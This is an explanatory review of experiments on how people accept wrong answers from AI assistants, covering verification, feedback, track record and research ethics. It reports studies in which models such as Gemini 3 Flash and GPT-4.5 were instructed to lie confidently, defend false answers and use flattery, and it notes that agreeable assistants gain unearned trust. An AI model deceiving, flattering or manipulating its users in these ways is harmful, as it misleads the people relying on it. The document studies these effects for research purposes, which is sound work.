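An obvious objection is that these participants behaved sensibly. If chatbots are usually right, accepting their answers is a good policy, and an experimenter can't show otherwise by picking out cases where it fails.

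Shaw and Nave accept much of this. They write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may be optimal where the system is statistically better than the person. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Is AI Changing How We Make Decisions?*, Shaw treats when it helps as the next question to study. Their data also support the objection more than the word "surrender" suggests. Averaged across trials with right and wrong advice, participants in the first experiment were about 51% accurate with the assistant, which was wrong half the time, and 46% accurate without it.

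In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave replies that a good AI system helps people when it is right and doesn't harm them when it is wrong. That is a reasonable goal for a designer, but it doesn't show that a user was unreasonable to accept a particular answer.

Marcoccia and colleagues answer the objection by arguing that, in their design, the assistant was nearly always wrong, so the fall in "I don't know" responses can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But whether delegation is sensible depends on what the participants knew, and nobody had told them that the assistant was unreliable on these questions. It was also reasonable to expect a chatbot to know the answers. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the vehicle question but were often right on the others. Paid participants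 with the assistant reported an average confidence of about 74 out of 100. If they were really that confident, answering was the right choice under a rule that favors answering above 50% confidence.

The payment results are better evidence against the objection. People who thought the assistant knew more than they did should have asked it at least as often when accuracy earned them money. They asked it less and got more answers right, which suggests that some of them had doubts they ignored when accuracy earned them nothing. Another explanation is that they may have looked up the answers elsewhere, which the researchers did not record. But people without an assistant had the same reason to search, and payment did not improve their accuracy in the fourth and fifth experiments.

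Valerio Capraro, one of the researchers, told IBM Think that people usually move only partway toward a human adviser's opinion, whereas these participants seemed to hand over the judgment entirely. The comparison is suggestive but loose, because a person can move partway toward someone else's estimate of a price but can't give an answer halfway between "monkey" and "falcon".

The time it takes to check an answer also matters, and it varies greatly between tasks. Suppose an assistant is right nine times in ten and each check means watching two minutes of video. A person who checks everything needs 20 minutes, on average, to catch each error. If the task is a puzzle that takes ten seconds to check and the assistant is wrong half the time, catching each error takes an average of 20 seconds. Accepting an answer unchecked is much easier to defend with the video than with the puzzle.

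### Matching the task to the question

A researcher who wants to find out whether people will open a source has to supply one and ask about facts that participants are unlikely to know or guess. A video task suits this purpose, and its results apply most directly to search tools that link to their material. Reasoning puzzles are a better model for help with budgets, homework or code, where users can often test an answer themselves. The researcher should first have people solve the same puzzles without the assistant, to see which errors they make anyway and measure how many of them could have caught the assistant's mistake.

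Questions without a source suit research on spoken answers and on summaries without links. Participants then need a clear way to decline to answer, and the penalty for a wrong answer should reflect how serious an error would be in the setting under study. To learn whether payment or feedback improves vigilance, a researcher needs four groups: payment only, feedback only, both, and neither.

If the assistant can also decline some questions, people treat its other answers differently, even though the design may seem more realistic. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave people an assistant for a series of personal finance decisions and, for some participants, withheld its advice on a random subset of them. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice they did get, while those who didn't tended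 to accept less. All the advice was sound, so the experiment can't show whether either group would have become better at rejecting bad advice.

To test whether vigilance is a stable trait, a researcher would have to give the same people several of these tasks. Someone who always plays the clip may still accept the wrong answer of 24 days to the lake puzzle, and someone who solves that puzzle may not think it worth spending two minutes on a museum's camera footage.

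## Making the assistant mislead, and telling participants afterwards

After choosing the questions, a researcher needs an assistant that gets them wrong. The researcher can instruct a capable model to lie, choose the false answers in advance, insert errors into otherwise correct output, or ask questions that a model gets wrong on its own. The method affects how closely the errors resemble ordinary mistakes and how easily the researcher can correct what participants were told.

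### Instructing a model to lie

Møller and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash a list of ways to answer wrongly. It could change a number, name, date or place, shift an event to another time, credit a remark to the wrong person, or swap a cause and its effect. It could also give a mostly accurate account with one crucial false detail. They told the model to state its claims confidently, refer to real moments in the video, and stick to any false claim it made. Each time a participant sent a message, they repeated the instruction to answer wrongly.

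An assistant built this way can reply to any question, so participants can chat with it as they would with a real one. The researcher controls when it starts lying but not which lies it tells. One participant may read that 40% of the Louvre's rooms have cameras and another that 70% do, and the researcher can't test in advance which figure is easier to believe.

The model may also lie badly. In an early test, *Large Language Models as Misleading Assistants in Conversation* (Hou, Shi and colleagues, 2024) used a second language model in place of a human user. This model answered multiple-choice questions about a long text after seeing at most part of it, and could consult GPT-4, which had the text. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the right answer and told it to lie subtly, the second model's accuracy was only 3.6 to 7 points lower than with a truthful assistant. When they gave GPT-4 a wrong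 answer presented as correct and told it to be helpful, accuracy was 15.2 to 23 points lower. Hou and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made GPT-4 less inclined to deceive on request. Even with a deceptive assistant, the second model did better than with none, presumably because the replies contained some true information about the text.

Gemini 3 Flash was much more reliable at following its instruction to lie in the video experiment. Another model might refuse, hedge its claims or accidentally reveal the truth, so researchers have to check the actual replies.

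### Fixing the answers in advance

With fixed answers, every participant sees the same falsehood and the researcher can vet it first. But participants can ask follow-up questions only if a model defends the fixed answer in a live chat, and it may not defend it well. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, assigned models an answer to argue for and found that some wrong answers were hard to defend coherently.

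Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, used fixed answers to test whether a false explanation misleads people more than an incorrect label with no explanation. For 40 true and false headlines, they had GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, complete the sentences "This is TRUE because..." and "This is FALSE because..." five times each. For a true headline, the deceptive explanations were the completions that called it false.

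A program ranked the completions by how closely they matched the headline and how little repetition they contained. The researchers then checked the facts and logic of the top-ranked ones by hand, after instruction from a professional fact-checker. They ended up with 28 headlines, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation. The two kinds did not differ noticeably in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity.

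The researchers recruited 596 people in the United States through Prolific, and 589 passed an attention check. Each participant rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw the AI system's verdict on each, and could then revise the rating. Some participants saw only a label ("This is true" or "This is false"), while others also saw an explanation. Everyone received a mixture of honest and deceptive feedback.

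The main analysis covers 11,780 observations about headlines, which works out to exactly 20 for each of the 589 people. But the researchers also say they assigned some participants to trivia statements instead, and they report another 12,200 observations for those statements, so it is unclear how many people the headline results come from.

Deceptive labels alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. The baseline appears to be honest feedback. If so, the figures for labels include both the loss of good advice and the effect of bad advice.

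Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This comparison, which gives the paper its title, is weaker evidence than the comparison with bare labels. The researchers did not preregister it, and they measured how far ratings moved in either direction. Someone who first rates a true headline 4 can move up only one point after an honest explanation but down three after a deceptive one. If first ratings leaned toward the truth, deceptive explanations could have produced larger changes without being more convincing.

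Danry and colleagues found that when a headline was false, logically invalid deceptive explanations produced belief ratings 0.35 points lower than logically valid ones. Validity made no clear difference when the headline was true. The researchers called an explanation logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the AI system's verdict was right. For example, if the system says that a headline about a museum theft is true, "the police confirmed the theft" is a valid explanation, but "museums are often short of guards" is not.

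Personal characteristics offered little protection. People who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test were not noticeably better at resisting deceptive feedback. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a false headline's topic believed it slightly more when a deceptive explanation supported the headline.

Participants had no source to open, so the experiment measured changes in belief, not whether people would check. The researchers also selected the explanations for quality. They argue that anyone running a misinformation campaign would probably do the same, which is reasonable, but selecting them this way makes the results less informative about accidental errors.

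### Inserting errors into sound output

AI summaries that contain errors are usually mostly correct. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, reproduced this by planting errors in a GPT-4 assistant's output. Their 77 participants had 15 minutes to summarize a 700-word article about sneezing, and the assistant's summary contained 11 altered facts. One alteration changed what sneezing flushes out from particulates to cells. Participants also planned a trip to Copenhagen with an assistant whose output had 20 planted errors, including wrong admission prices and attractions that are not in the city.

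This method lets researchers choose how many errors to plant and how hard they are to find, then count how many remain in the participant's work. But in an open-ended task, participants may never come across some of the errors. Liu and colleagues divided the number of errors left in each travel plan by 20, the total planted. A participant who asked about only a few attractions could therefore score better than one who asked about many, without checking anything.

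They also set a task with a fixed wrong answer, in which participants ranked 15 items by how useful they would be for survival on the moon or in the desert. They left items in place if people in a pilot study had ranked them nearly correctly, because moving those would have exposed the assistant too quickly. Some of its claims were still implausible. For example, it could justify ranking matches highly by saying they were crucial on the moon because oxygen was limited. One participant asked, "But there is no air on the moon?"

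In the ranking task, the assistant gave false justifications when participants asked for reasons, and in the summary task it stuck to its errors when challenged. One participant who disagreed with its ranking discussed the reasons with it and reported that "it convinced me." This participant had noticed a possible problem but checked with the assistant instead of an independent source. Liu and colleagues defend the persistence by citing evidence that real models often stick to wrong answers. Real models also sometimes back down when challenged, and one that did so would have given this participant a better chance of discovering the error.

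### Using a model's own mistakes

The most realistic wrong answers are those a model gives without being told to mislead. Marcoccia and colleagues obtained them by asking about film details that models tend to invent. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people deal with AI errors, lists two other examples. Bean and colleagues planted no errors and had members of the public use language models to assess ten medical scenarios. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants some tasks that AI could do well and others that it could not.

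Researchers have much less control when they rely on natural errors. In the medical study, people with a model's help identified the relevant conditions less often than the models did alone, and no more often than people using their usual resources. Blanchard and colleagues note that such a gap can arise from the interaction as well as from the model's errors. A researcher can't tell from the final score whether a participant accepted bad advice, ignored good advice or left out a symptom when describing the case.

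A model may also be right by accident, as it was in two of the 18 recorded film answers. After an update, the model may correctly answer a question it used to get wrong. Recording the answers prevents this and gives every participant the same error.

### Do results from lies apply to ordinary errors?

Experiments with lying assistants may exaggerate the danger of ordinary errors, because real errors may come with a hedge or contradict each other when someone asks the same question twice. Falsehoods backed by logically invalid explanations were less convincing, at least for false headlines, which gives some support to this view.

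On the other hand, an honest mistake can be very persuasive. GPT-4 misled the other model more when it argued for a wrong answer it had been told was right than when it was told to lie. In the film experiments, people readily accepted real model errors. An accidental error may also be harder to catch with a quick check than an invented one. Suppose a clip gives one figure for rooms with cameras and another for rooms with guards, and an assistant confuses the two. A participant who skips through the clip may hear the figure the assistant gave and take it as confirmation.

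So it isn't safe to assume that a lie is always more convincing than a mistake. A researcher could test this by collecting a model's real errors on a set of questions, writing false answers to the same questions, and randomly assigning participants to see one or the other. If people accepted both about equally often, results from a lying assistant would be a reasonable guide to ordinary errors on similar questions. Until that is shown, those results are best treated as evidence about confident, consistent falsehoods. Liu and colleagues similarly acknowledge that planted errors don't fully capture the randomness of natural ones.

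### Checking that the assistant was wrong

A manipulation check shows whether the assistant was wrong when the researchers meant it to be. Without one, a high accuracy score could mean either that participants noticed the false answers or that the assistant never gave any. Researchers can check fixed answers before the experiment starts, but they have to check a live model's replies afterwards.

Møller and colleagues used the models that graded participants' answers to judge the assistant's replies too. In the deceiving round, the deceptive assistant was right in 10.1% of responses about long videos and 8.3% about short ones, while the helpful assistant was right in 88.9% and 91.2%. A difference this large leaves little doubt that the deception worked overall.

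The percentages are less exact than they look because the judges had to mark each reply against a list of facts from the video, made up of the answers to the researchers' own questions about it. The table shows how the marking rule applies to some invented replies to the question about the Louvre's cameras. According to the clip, 75% of the rooms have cameras and the robbery began 30 minutes after opening.

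| Assistant's reply | Mark | What the participant learns |
|---|---|---|
| "40% of the rooms." | Incorrect | A false answer |
| "75% of the rooms." | Correct | The true answer |
| "I can't tell from this video." | Correct | Nothing |
| "75%. The thieves struck two hours after opening." | Incorrect | The true answer, with a false detail |
| "Hello! How can I help?" | Not counted | Nothing |

Refusals and vague replies count as correct because they don't misinform anyone. That makes sense for measuring misinformation, but the 10.1% and 8.3% may include replies that gave no answer. The rule could also raise the helpful assistant's score by counting unhelpful replies as correct.

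The fourth reply shows an error in the other direction. The judges had to mark a reply incorrect if it contradicted any fact on the list, even one the participant hadn't asked about. The researchers had told the assistant to mix true details with false ones, so some replies marked incorrect may have contained the answer the participant needed. The researchers report checking the judges' marking of participants' answers against human markers, but not their marking of the assistant's replies.

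A better check would compare each reply with the question the participant was trying to answer, and sort the replies into true answers, false answers and non-answers. Researchers could then count the participants who received a false answer to each question. That count matters more than the share of false replies, because a participant who asks the same thing five times is counted five times in that share.

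### Consent and warnings

The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows deception in research only if the study's likely value justifies it and no effective alternative is feasible. Researchers must explain the deception as early as they can and let participants withdraw their data. These duties still apply when the wrong answers are a model's own mistakes, because a researcher who knows that an answer is wrong and presents it as help is misleading the participant.

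Researchers at the University of Zurich experimented on Reddit users without their knowledge or consent. They posted AI-written comments under invented identities on r/changemyview, a forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. When the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, users protested and Reddit threatened legal action. The researchers decided not to publish the results.

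Participants in the video experiment had agreed to join a study, but the instructions described the assistant only as a tool that had analyzed the videos. Møller and colleagues disclosed the deception at the end. Danry and colleagues told people beforehand that they would answer questions about their attitudes to information and AI, and told them afterwards that some of the feedback had been deceptive. Liu and colleagues' consent form doesn't mention errors. Jones and colleagues did warn participants in the consent form that the study involved some deception.

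Warning participants early respects their choice but may change the behavior under study. Someone who expects a trick may play every video, even if they would never check an assistant's answers at home. Giving every group the same warning keeps the comparison fair, but it could still make over-reliance look rarer than it is. It could also reduce the time people save with a helpful assistant, because they would check its answers too.

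The size of this effect is uncertain. Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings about AI errors had weak and mixed effects in the studies they reviewed. A notice that the experimenters may deceive participants is different, because it might lead people to suspect the videos or the instructions instead of the assistant. Researchers could measure the effect by randomly assigning participants to consent forms with or without a general warning.

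Late disclosure can also harm later research. People on platforms such as Prolific take part in many studies, and someone who has learned that one assistant lied may distrust the next. Many experimental economists avoid deception for this reason.

### Correcting what participants learned

Participants may go on believing a falsehood unless the researchers correct it. Møller and colleagues told participants that an assistant in the study may have given them incorrect information, but they don't say whether they supplied the true answers. Participants can't tell from a general notice which of their nine answers to doubt. If everyone received the same notice, people who had the helpful assistant could even start to doubt things that were true.

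A more specific correction appears to work, at least at first. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers had a model argue for conspiracy theories. They then told participants that the model had misled them, and another instance of the model rebutted each false claim. Participants' belief in the theories fell by 19.2 points, which was more than the first conversation had raised it. Because participants received the disclosure and the rebuttals together, the result doesn't show that disclosure alone would be enough.

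There is less evidence about how long corrections last. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports two experiments, with 472 and 1,042 people who held conspiratorial views about the 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump or the 2025 killing of Charlie Kirk. Conversations with a model reduced those beliefs. One to two months later, participants' belief in different conspiracy theories was lower in some analyses but not in others. These people had formed their views before the study, and the follow-up concerned other theories, so the findings are weak evidence about whether someone will remember a correction to an AI system's false claim about a museum.

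How researchers produce the false answers affects how easily they can correct them. With fixed answers, they can write the corrections before the study begins. A live model may produce unplanned falsehoods, possibly about real people such as the Louvre suspects or those who died on the Titan. The researchers then need to save each conversation and correct what that participant read. For the video experiment, a final page could show each question beside the assistant's reply, the true answer and a link to the moment in the clip that confirms it. Asking the same questions again a month later would show whether the correction had lasted.

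## Track record and feedback

Researchers sometimes tell participants at the end of an experiment that the assistant was wrong, but people who use an assistant every day have to find this out for themselves. If they find out quickly, an unreliable assistant will soon lose its influence, and an experiment with a single round of deception will overstate the danger. Jones and colleagues tested this in four experiments. They gave people an advisor that was always right, right half the time or never right, and then measured how often it talked them out of an answer.

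### Five conversations with an advisor

The researchers wrote 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. One asks whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when someone in a canoe drops a rock from the canoe into the pool. (It goes down.) The questions were hard enough that students in the first experiment got 49% right, no better than guessing.

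Participants answered all 30 questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. They then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" in a chat window, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In the first three experiments, the advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Its hidden instructions gave it an answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. Participants were told in their own instructions that the advisor might not always be correct.

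The first four conversations established the advisor's track record, with the advisor arguing for the right answer in all four, in two or in none. The fifth conversation was the test. The advisor always argued against the participant's first answer, and the researchers counted a success if the participant switched.

Some people would switch without any persuasion, especially if their first answer was a guess. Jones and colleagues therefore compared the advisor's success with a chance baseline of (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is the participant's initial confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. The baseline ranges from 0% for someone who is certain to 50% for someone who has no idea. For people whose confidence averages 0.2, it is 40%, so an advisor that wins over 61% of them beats chance by only about 21 percentage points.

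The researchers assumed the baseline rather than measuring it. When participants were at least 90% confident in an answer, they were wrong 45% of the time, so some might have changed their minds on a second look. A group that answered again without an advisor would have shown how many. Comparisons between advisors with different records don't depend on the formula, because the researchers assigned the records at random.

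### What people learned

The 123 students in the first experiment saw the correct answer after each conversation, but the 128 in the second did not. In both experiments, the final question was one the participant had little confidence about, and the advisor was right about it half the time.

The third experiment, with 420 students, assigned feedback at random and gave the advisor a harder task. The final question was the one that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the advisor always had to argue for a wrong answer. Instead of a conversation, some participants got a one-line hint that stated the advisor's answer without reasons.

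The table shows how often participants switched to the advisor's answer on the final question. The baseline for the second experiment follows from the participants' average confidence.

| Experiment | Feedback | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before | Chance baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% | 40% |
| Second, conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% | about 39% |
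| Third, conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% | about 3% |
| Third, conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% | about 3% |
| Third, hint only | Yes | 25% | – | 6% | about 3% |
| Third, hint only | No | 19% | – | 16% | about 3% |

With feedback, people relied much less on an advisor that had always been wrong than on one that had always been right. Without feedback, the advisor's record made no detectable difference. The third experiment found a 10-point gap in favor of the always-wrong advisor, but this could be due to chance.

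Even with feedback, participants in the first experiment who had an always-wrong advisor did not fully learn the pattern. There were only two options, so the right answer was always the one the advisor rejected, and a participant who had fully learned this would never have switched to the advisor's answer. By the fourth conversation, participants switched in only 35% of disagreements. On the final question, where they had little confidence in their own answer, they switched in 61%. They did so despite distrusting the advisor, rating their likelihood of following its advice in real life at only 2.5 out of 7.

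Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment always combined feedback with payment, so it left open whether feedback alone changes reliance. Jones and colleagues paid nothing for accuracy, and their results indicate that it can.

Feedback confirming that an assistant has been right so far also makes people more vulnerable to its next error. In the third experiment, 67% of participants who had seen the advisor's perfect record confirmed gave up a correct answer on its advice, compared with 38% of those who hadn't. Each group had at least 39 people, so the 29-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

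### What the conversation adds

Conversations changed 42% of participants' answers in the third experiment, while hints changed 17%. But people also learned from feedback about hints, and the main analysis found no clear difference between hints and conversations in how much the advisor's track record mattered. Jones and colleagues take this as a sign that people treated the advisor's answer as a cue that had proved good or bad. An advisor seems to benefit separately from arguing well and from having been right before. The track record may have affected participants' confidence more in conversations, but this secondary result was barely significant.

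To see what made the arguments persuasive, the researchers had a language model label the tactics in 3,563 conversations from all four experiments. The advisor was more likely to succeed when its first message included flattery, but this is only a correlation. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4.5 in the fourth experiment, often persuaded people even though it flattered them in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

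Participants who said they had studied a subject were no better at resisting the advisor on that subject. People who enjoy effortful thinking resisted slightly more.

### Why older studies found learning without feedback

Jones and colleagues expected people to learn something even without feedback, because people had done so in earlier experiments with human or simulated human advisors. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, studied how people weigh others' opinions and how advisors gain a reputation. As Jones and colleagues describe it, participants guessed the years of historical events and received an advisor's estimate with a range around it. They could learn about the advisor from these numbers. For example, if an advisor gives a range from 1100 to 2020 for the signing of the US Constitution, the advisor clearly has little idea. Anyone who knows roughly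 when the country was founded can tell that an advisor who estimates 1450 is ignorant. An estimate of 1778 may remind participants of what they half know, and so raise their opinion of the advisor.

A choice between "up" and "down" reveals much less. An AI advisor can also explain away an answer that looks odd, while a bare number comes with no explanation.

Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, studied agreement as another way to learn without feedback. Their participants saw two boxes of dots for a fraction of a second, judged which had more, heard a recorded advisor's opinion and then gave a final answer. Some advisors were right 80% of the time and others 60%. In the first experiment, with 46 people, the better advisors had more influence on participants' answers even in the group that got no feedback. That group also rated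 the better advisors as more trustworthy, but the difference could have been due to chance.

If two people judge independently, one right with probability *a* and the other with probability *b*, they agree with probability *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), the chance that both are right plus the chance that both are wrong. The dot task kept participants at about 70% accuracy, so they would agree with an 80% advisor on 62 trials in 100 and with a 60% advisor on 54. Each advisor appeared 100 times, which gave participants time to notice the difference.

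If the participant is right only half the time (*a* = 0.5), the formula gives 50% agreement whatever the advisor's accuracy, so the participant can't judge that accuracy by how often they agree. This was the case in the first four conversations of the AI experiments, because Jones and colleagues chose two questions that the participant had answered correctly and two that they hadn't. An advisor that was always right agreed with the two correct answers and disputed the two wrong ones, while an advisor that was always wrong did the reverse. Without feedback, the participant saw two agreements and two disagreements in both cases.

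Participants also could not use their own confidence to judge the assistant. Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people lose more trust in an advisor who disagrees with them when they are sure of their own answer. That works if confident answers are usually right, but the AI experiments used questions on which participants' confident answers were wrong as often as right.

Jones and colleagues give this design as a likely reason for the conflict with the dot experiments. They removed agreement as a cue, so participants without feedback could judge the advisor only by its arguments. The arguments in four short conversations weren't enough, but this result doesn't rule out that people can learn without being told the answers, especially on subjects where their confident beliefs are mostly true.

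Judging advisors by their agreement can mislead people. In a second dot experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung varied accuracy and agreement separately. Without feedback, participants' trust ratings followed how often an advisor agreed with them. Accuracy made no difference to the ratings, though it had a small effect on how far participants shifted their answers. In a third experiment, all the advisors were equally accurate and agreed equally often overall, but one agreed mainly when the participant was confident. Participants without feedback trusted this advisor more than one whose agreement did not depend on their confidence. Participants with feedback trusted it less than one that agreed mainly when they were unsure, which is when agreement is most useful. An assistant that tends to agree with its user could therefore gain trust without being accurate.

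### Resisting a false claim without distrusting the advisor

People did sometimes notice that an argument was bad. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the truth of the AI advisor's claim was unrelated to its track record. In these, the advisor won 81% of disagreements when it argued for the truth and 71% when it argued for a falsehood.

The advantage grew with participants' initial confidence, from about 1 percentage point at 50% confidence to about 17 at 90%. Most of the change came from people who had been right at first. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the advisor's estimated success at talking them out of the right answer fell from 82% to 60%. Someone with only a vague idea about a topic is therefore about as easy to move toward a false answer as toward a true one.

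This effect seems to require conversation. In the first four rounds of the third experiment, when participants without feedback initially disagreed with the advisor, they accepted 81% of its true answers and 48% of its false ones if they could talk to it. If they got only hints, they accepted true answers no more often than false ones. Apparently, hearing the reasons for a false answer led some people to reject it when they would have accepted the answer alone.

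Part of the advantage for true claims came from AI advisors conceding when they had to defend false ones. In one question, a version of the lake puzzle, a sourdough starter doubles daily and fills its jar on day 10, so the jar is half full on day 9. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it conceded in 54% of conversations. Across all questions, AI advisors conceded in 8% of conversations where they had to defend a false claim. Without those conversations, the overall advantage for true claims falls just short of statistical significance, although the link with confidence remains. A manipulation check would catch such concessions.

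Resisting false claims did not make people warier of the advisor. Participants without feedback rejected many of the always-wrong advisor's claims in the early rounds, then followed it on the final question as often as others followed an advisor that had always been right. Jones and colleagues suggest that these participants were sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the advisor was unreliable. Consistent with this, participants in the second experiment thought that the always-right advisor had made false statements less often than the always-wrong one (3.0 against 4.0 on a 7-point scale), yet followed both equally often.

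### Mistaken or lying?

Participants also rated how likely it was that the advisor had made errors and that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers. In the first experiment, they rated the always-wrong advisor 5.7 out of 7 for error and 5.9 for deliberate deception, and the half-right advisor 4.9 for both. People learned from the feedback that the advisor was wrong, but not whether it was mistaken or deceptive.

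The ratings can't show this conclusively, because a participant could sensibly rate both explanations as likely. A forced choice between them would be a stricter test. The distinction matters because users should respond differently to a mistaken assistant and a deceptive one. They can ask a mistaken assistant to check its work and may reasonably trust it on easier subjects. An assistant instructed to mislead will defend its answer, so asking it to check may leave the user more convinced.

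### AI and human advisors

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors. Jones and colleagues recruited participants on Prolific and kept data from 386, of whom 263 received advice. The human advisors were other participants, who had answered the same questions and then had to argue for an assigned answer, whether they believed it or not. Advice recipients got feedback after each conversation, and their advisor was right in either all or half of the first four conversations. The researchers matched the final question to the earlier ones in confidence, and the advisor's final claim was true about half the time.

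Across all five conversations, people ended up with the AI advisor's answer 83% of the time and the human advisor's 65% of the time. These figures include conversations where the person and the advisor agreed from the start. The next table covers only disagreements.

| Advisor | First conversation | Final, always right before | Final, half right before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 90% | 55% |
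| Human | 50% | 51% | 45% |

A perfect record helped GPT-5 a great deal but helped the human advisors little or not at all. Jones and colleagues suggest that the humans often couldn't explain why their assigned answer was right. When the humans argued for a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One claimed that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity." In such cases, feedback confirmed the answer, but the explanation gave participants little reason to credit the advisor.

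Another possible explanation, though the evidence for it is thin, is that people read more into a machine's record because they expect it to be more consistent than a person. The researchers hadn't told participants what kind of advisor they would get, and 53% of those with a human advisor thought it was an AI. These participants were about as likely to follow their advisor as those who thought it was human.

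The study compared GPT-5 with untrained people who typed short messages, so it doesn't show how GPT-5 would do against a teacher or a doctor. The assignment was also not fully random. Nearly half of the participants with an AI advisor got one because no human partner was available within three minutes. Leaving these participants out did not change the main results.

Jones and colleagues conclude from the high success rate in the first conversation that trust in AI advisors starts high and is "lost rather than gained." GPT-5's success rate later rose from 83% to 90%. That rise is within chance, but the first figure comes mostly from true claims, which are easier to defend, while half the final claims were false. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers compared the final result with first conversations that had a more similar mix of true and false claims, and success rose from 74% to 90%.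 Together with the difference between 67% and 38% in the third experiment, this suggests that a good record can add to trust if people see it confirmed.

### Students, short conversations and a withdrawn model

The evidence that people don't learn without feedback comes entirely from students at one American university, with an average age of about 21. The fourth experiment had older participants but gave all of them feedback, so it can't show whether they would have learned without it.

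The conversations were also brief, averaging 1.2 minutes in the first experiment, and participants had only five in one sitting. A regular user may have hundreds over several months. Regular users also get more feedback, including kinds the experiments left out, such as a recipe that fails or a colleague who objects, though it may arrive late or be hard to trace to the assistant.

OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4.5, so nobody can repeat the first three experiments exactly. A newer model might deceive more consistently. GPT-5 never conceded in its 702 conversations, but the researchers had also dropped the questions that produced the most concessions.

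The lack of payment could also matter, since Marcoccia and colleagues found that payment affects how often people ask for advice. Participants with something to lose might pay more attention to weak arguments and learn from them, but neither team tested that.

### What helpful rounds contribute

Experimenters may have a deceptive assistant answer truthfully at first to gain participants' trust, as Møller and colleagues did for two rounds. Without feedback, those rounds may build less trust than experimenters assume. Participants in the AI advisor experiments relied on the advisor from the start, and without feedback they followed it as often after four wrong answers as after four right ones. Researchers who give neither feedback nor a source could shorten the truthful phase and use the time for more false answers.

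This leaves the question open for the video experiment, because its participants could get feedback by playing the clip. Someone who checks a true answer in the first round sees that the assistant was right, and may then check less. The helpful rounds could therefore have a large effect on that person but hardly any on someone who never opens a clip. A researcher could test this by varying both the assistant's early record and whether the clips are available in the early rounds, then comparing how people respond to the same false answers.

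A source also lets people discover the deception, but how soon depends on how often they check. Suppose someone checks one answer in four, chosen at random, and checking a false answer always exposes it. The chance of catching at least one of three false answers is 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%. If a run of good answers leads them to check only one in ten, the chance falls to about 27%.

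## Recording checks and calculating reliance

To measure how often people check, an experimenter has to record what they do before they answer, because the answers alone don't show it. A participant who gets the Louvre question right may have guessed, and one who gets it wrong may have opened the clip and missed the relevant sentence. Each kind of record captures part of what participants do.

| Record | What it shows | What it misses |
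|---|---|---|
| Self-report | People's reasons, and checks on another device | Checks that people forget or prefer not to mention |
| Time per answer | Whether an answer took unusually long | Whether the person spent the time checking, rereading or resting |
| Playback log | Which part of a video played | Whether the person was listening |
| Pages and links opened | Whether the person went to another source | What they read there |
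| Copying and pasting | How much of the assistant's text went into the answer | Checks made before pasting, and short answers typed by hand |
| Order of actions | Whether the source came before or after the assistant's answer | Why the person opened it |

Researchers could try to fill the gaps by asking people to describe their thoughts while they work, but this can change how people behave. When Liu and colleagues tried it in pilot tests, participants stopped talking if unsupervised and had more to keep track of if supervised.

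### Who looks things up

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) recorded which web pages people opened while they answered questions with a chatbot. The 199 participants, recruited on Prolific, answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognize themselves in a mirror (bottlenose dolphins). Each question appeared with the chatbot's answer already displayed and a button that opened a Google search. The chatbot was wrong on three of the six questions. It wrote neutrally to some participants and warmly to others, with emojis and friendly remarks.

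Participants installed a browser extension that logged the address of every page they opened. The researchers separated chatbots and AI summaries from ordinary web pages. Eighty-two people opened an ordinary page for all six questions, 63 did so for none, and only 54 did so for some but not all.

People described their behavior differently when the researchers asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot. Of those who answered, 115 described checking under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong, and 33 said they always checked. The two counts don't cover exactly the same things, because someone could also check with a second chatbot. Still, many people who think they choose which answers to check seem to have a fixed habit.

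The researchers' statistical model supports this. It gives each participant a tendency to open ordinary pages. These tendencies had a variance of 28.5, compared with about 3.3 on the same scale for the remaining variation between one person's answers. Differences between people therefore accounted for about 90% of the variation that the measured factors didn't explain. Differences between questions had no detectable effect.

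People opened ordinary pages about as often when the chatbot's answer was true as when it was false. They opened them more often when they thought a question was too hard for a chatbot, but this suspicion led them to reject right answers as well as wrong ones.

People who trusted chatbots more also opened fewer ordinary pages. Yazan and colleagues interpret this as an effect of existing trust, but they measured trust after the task. Opening pages could instead have lowered people's trust by helping them catch the chatbot's errors.

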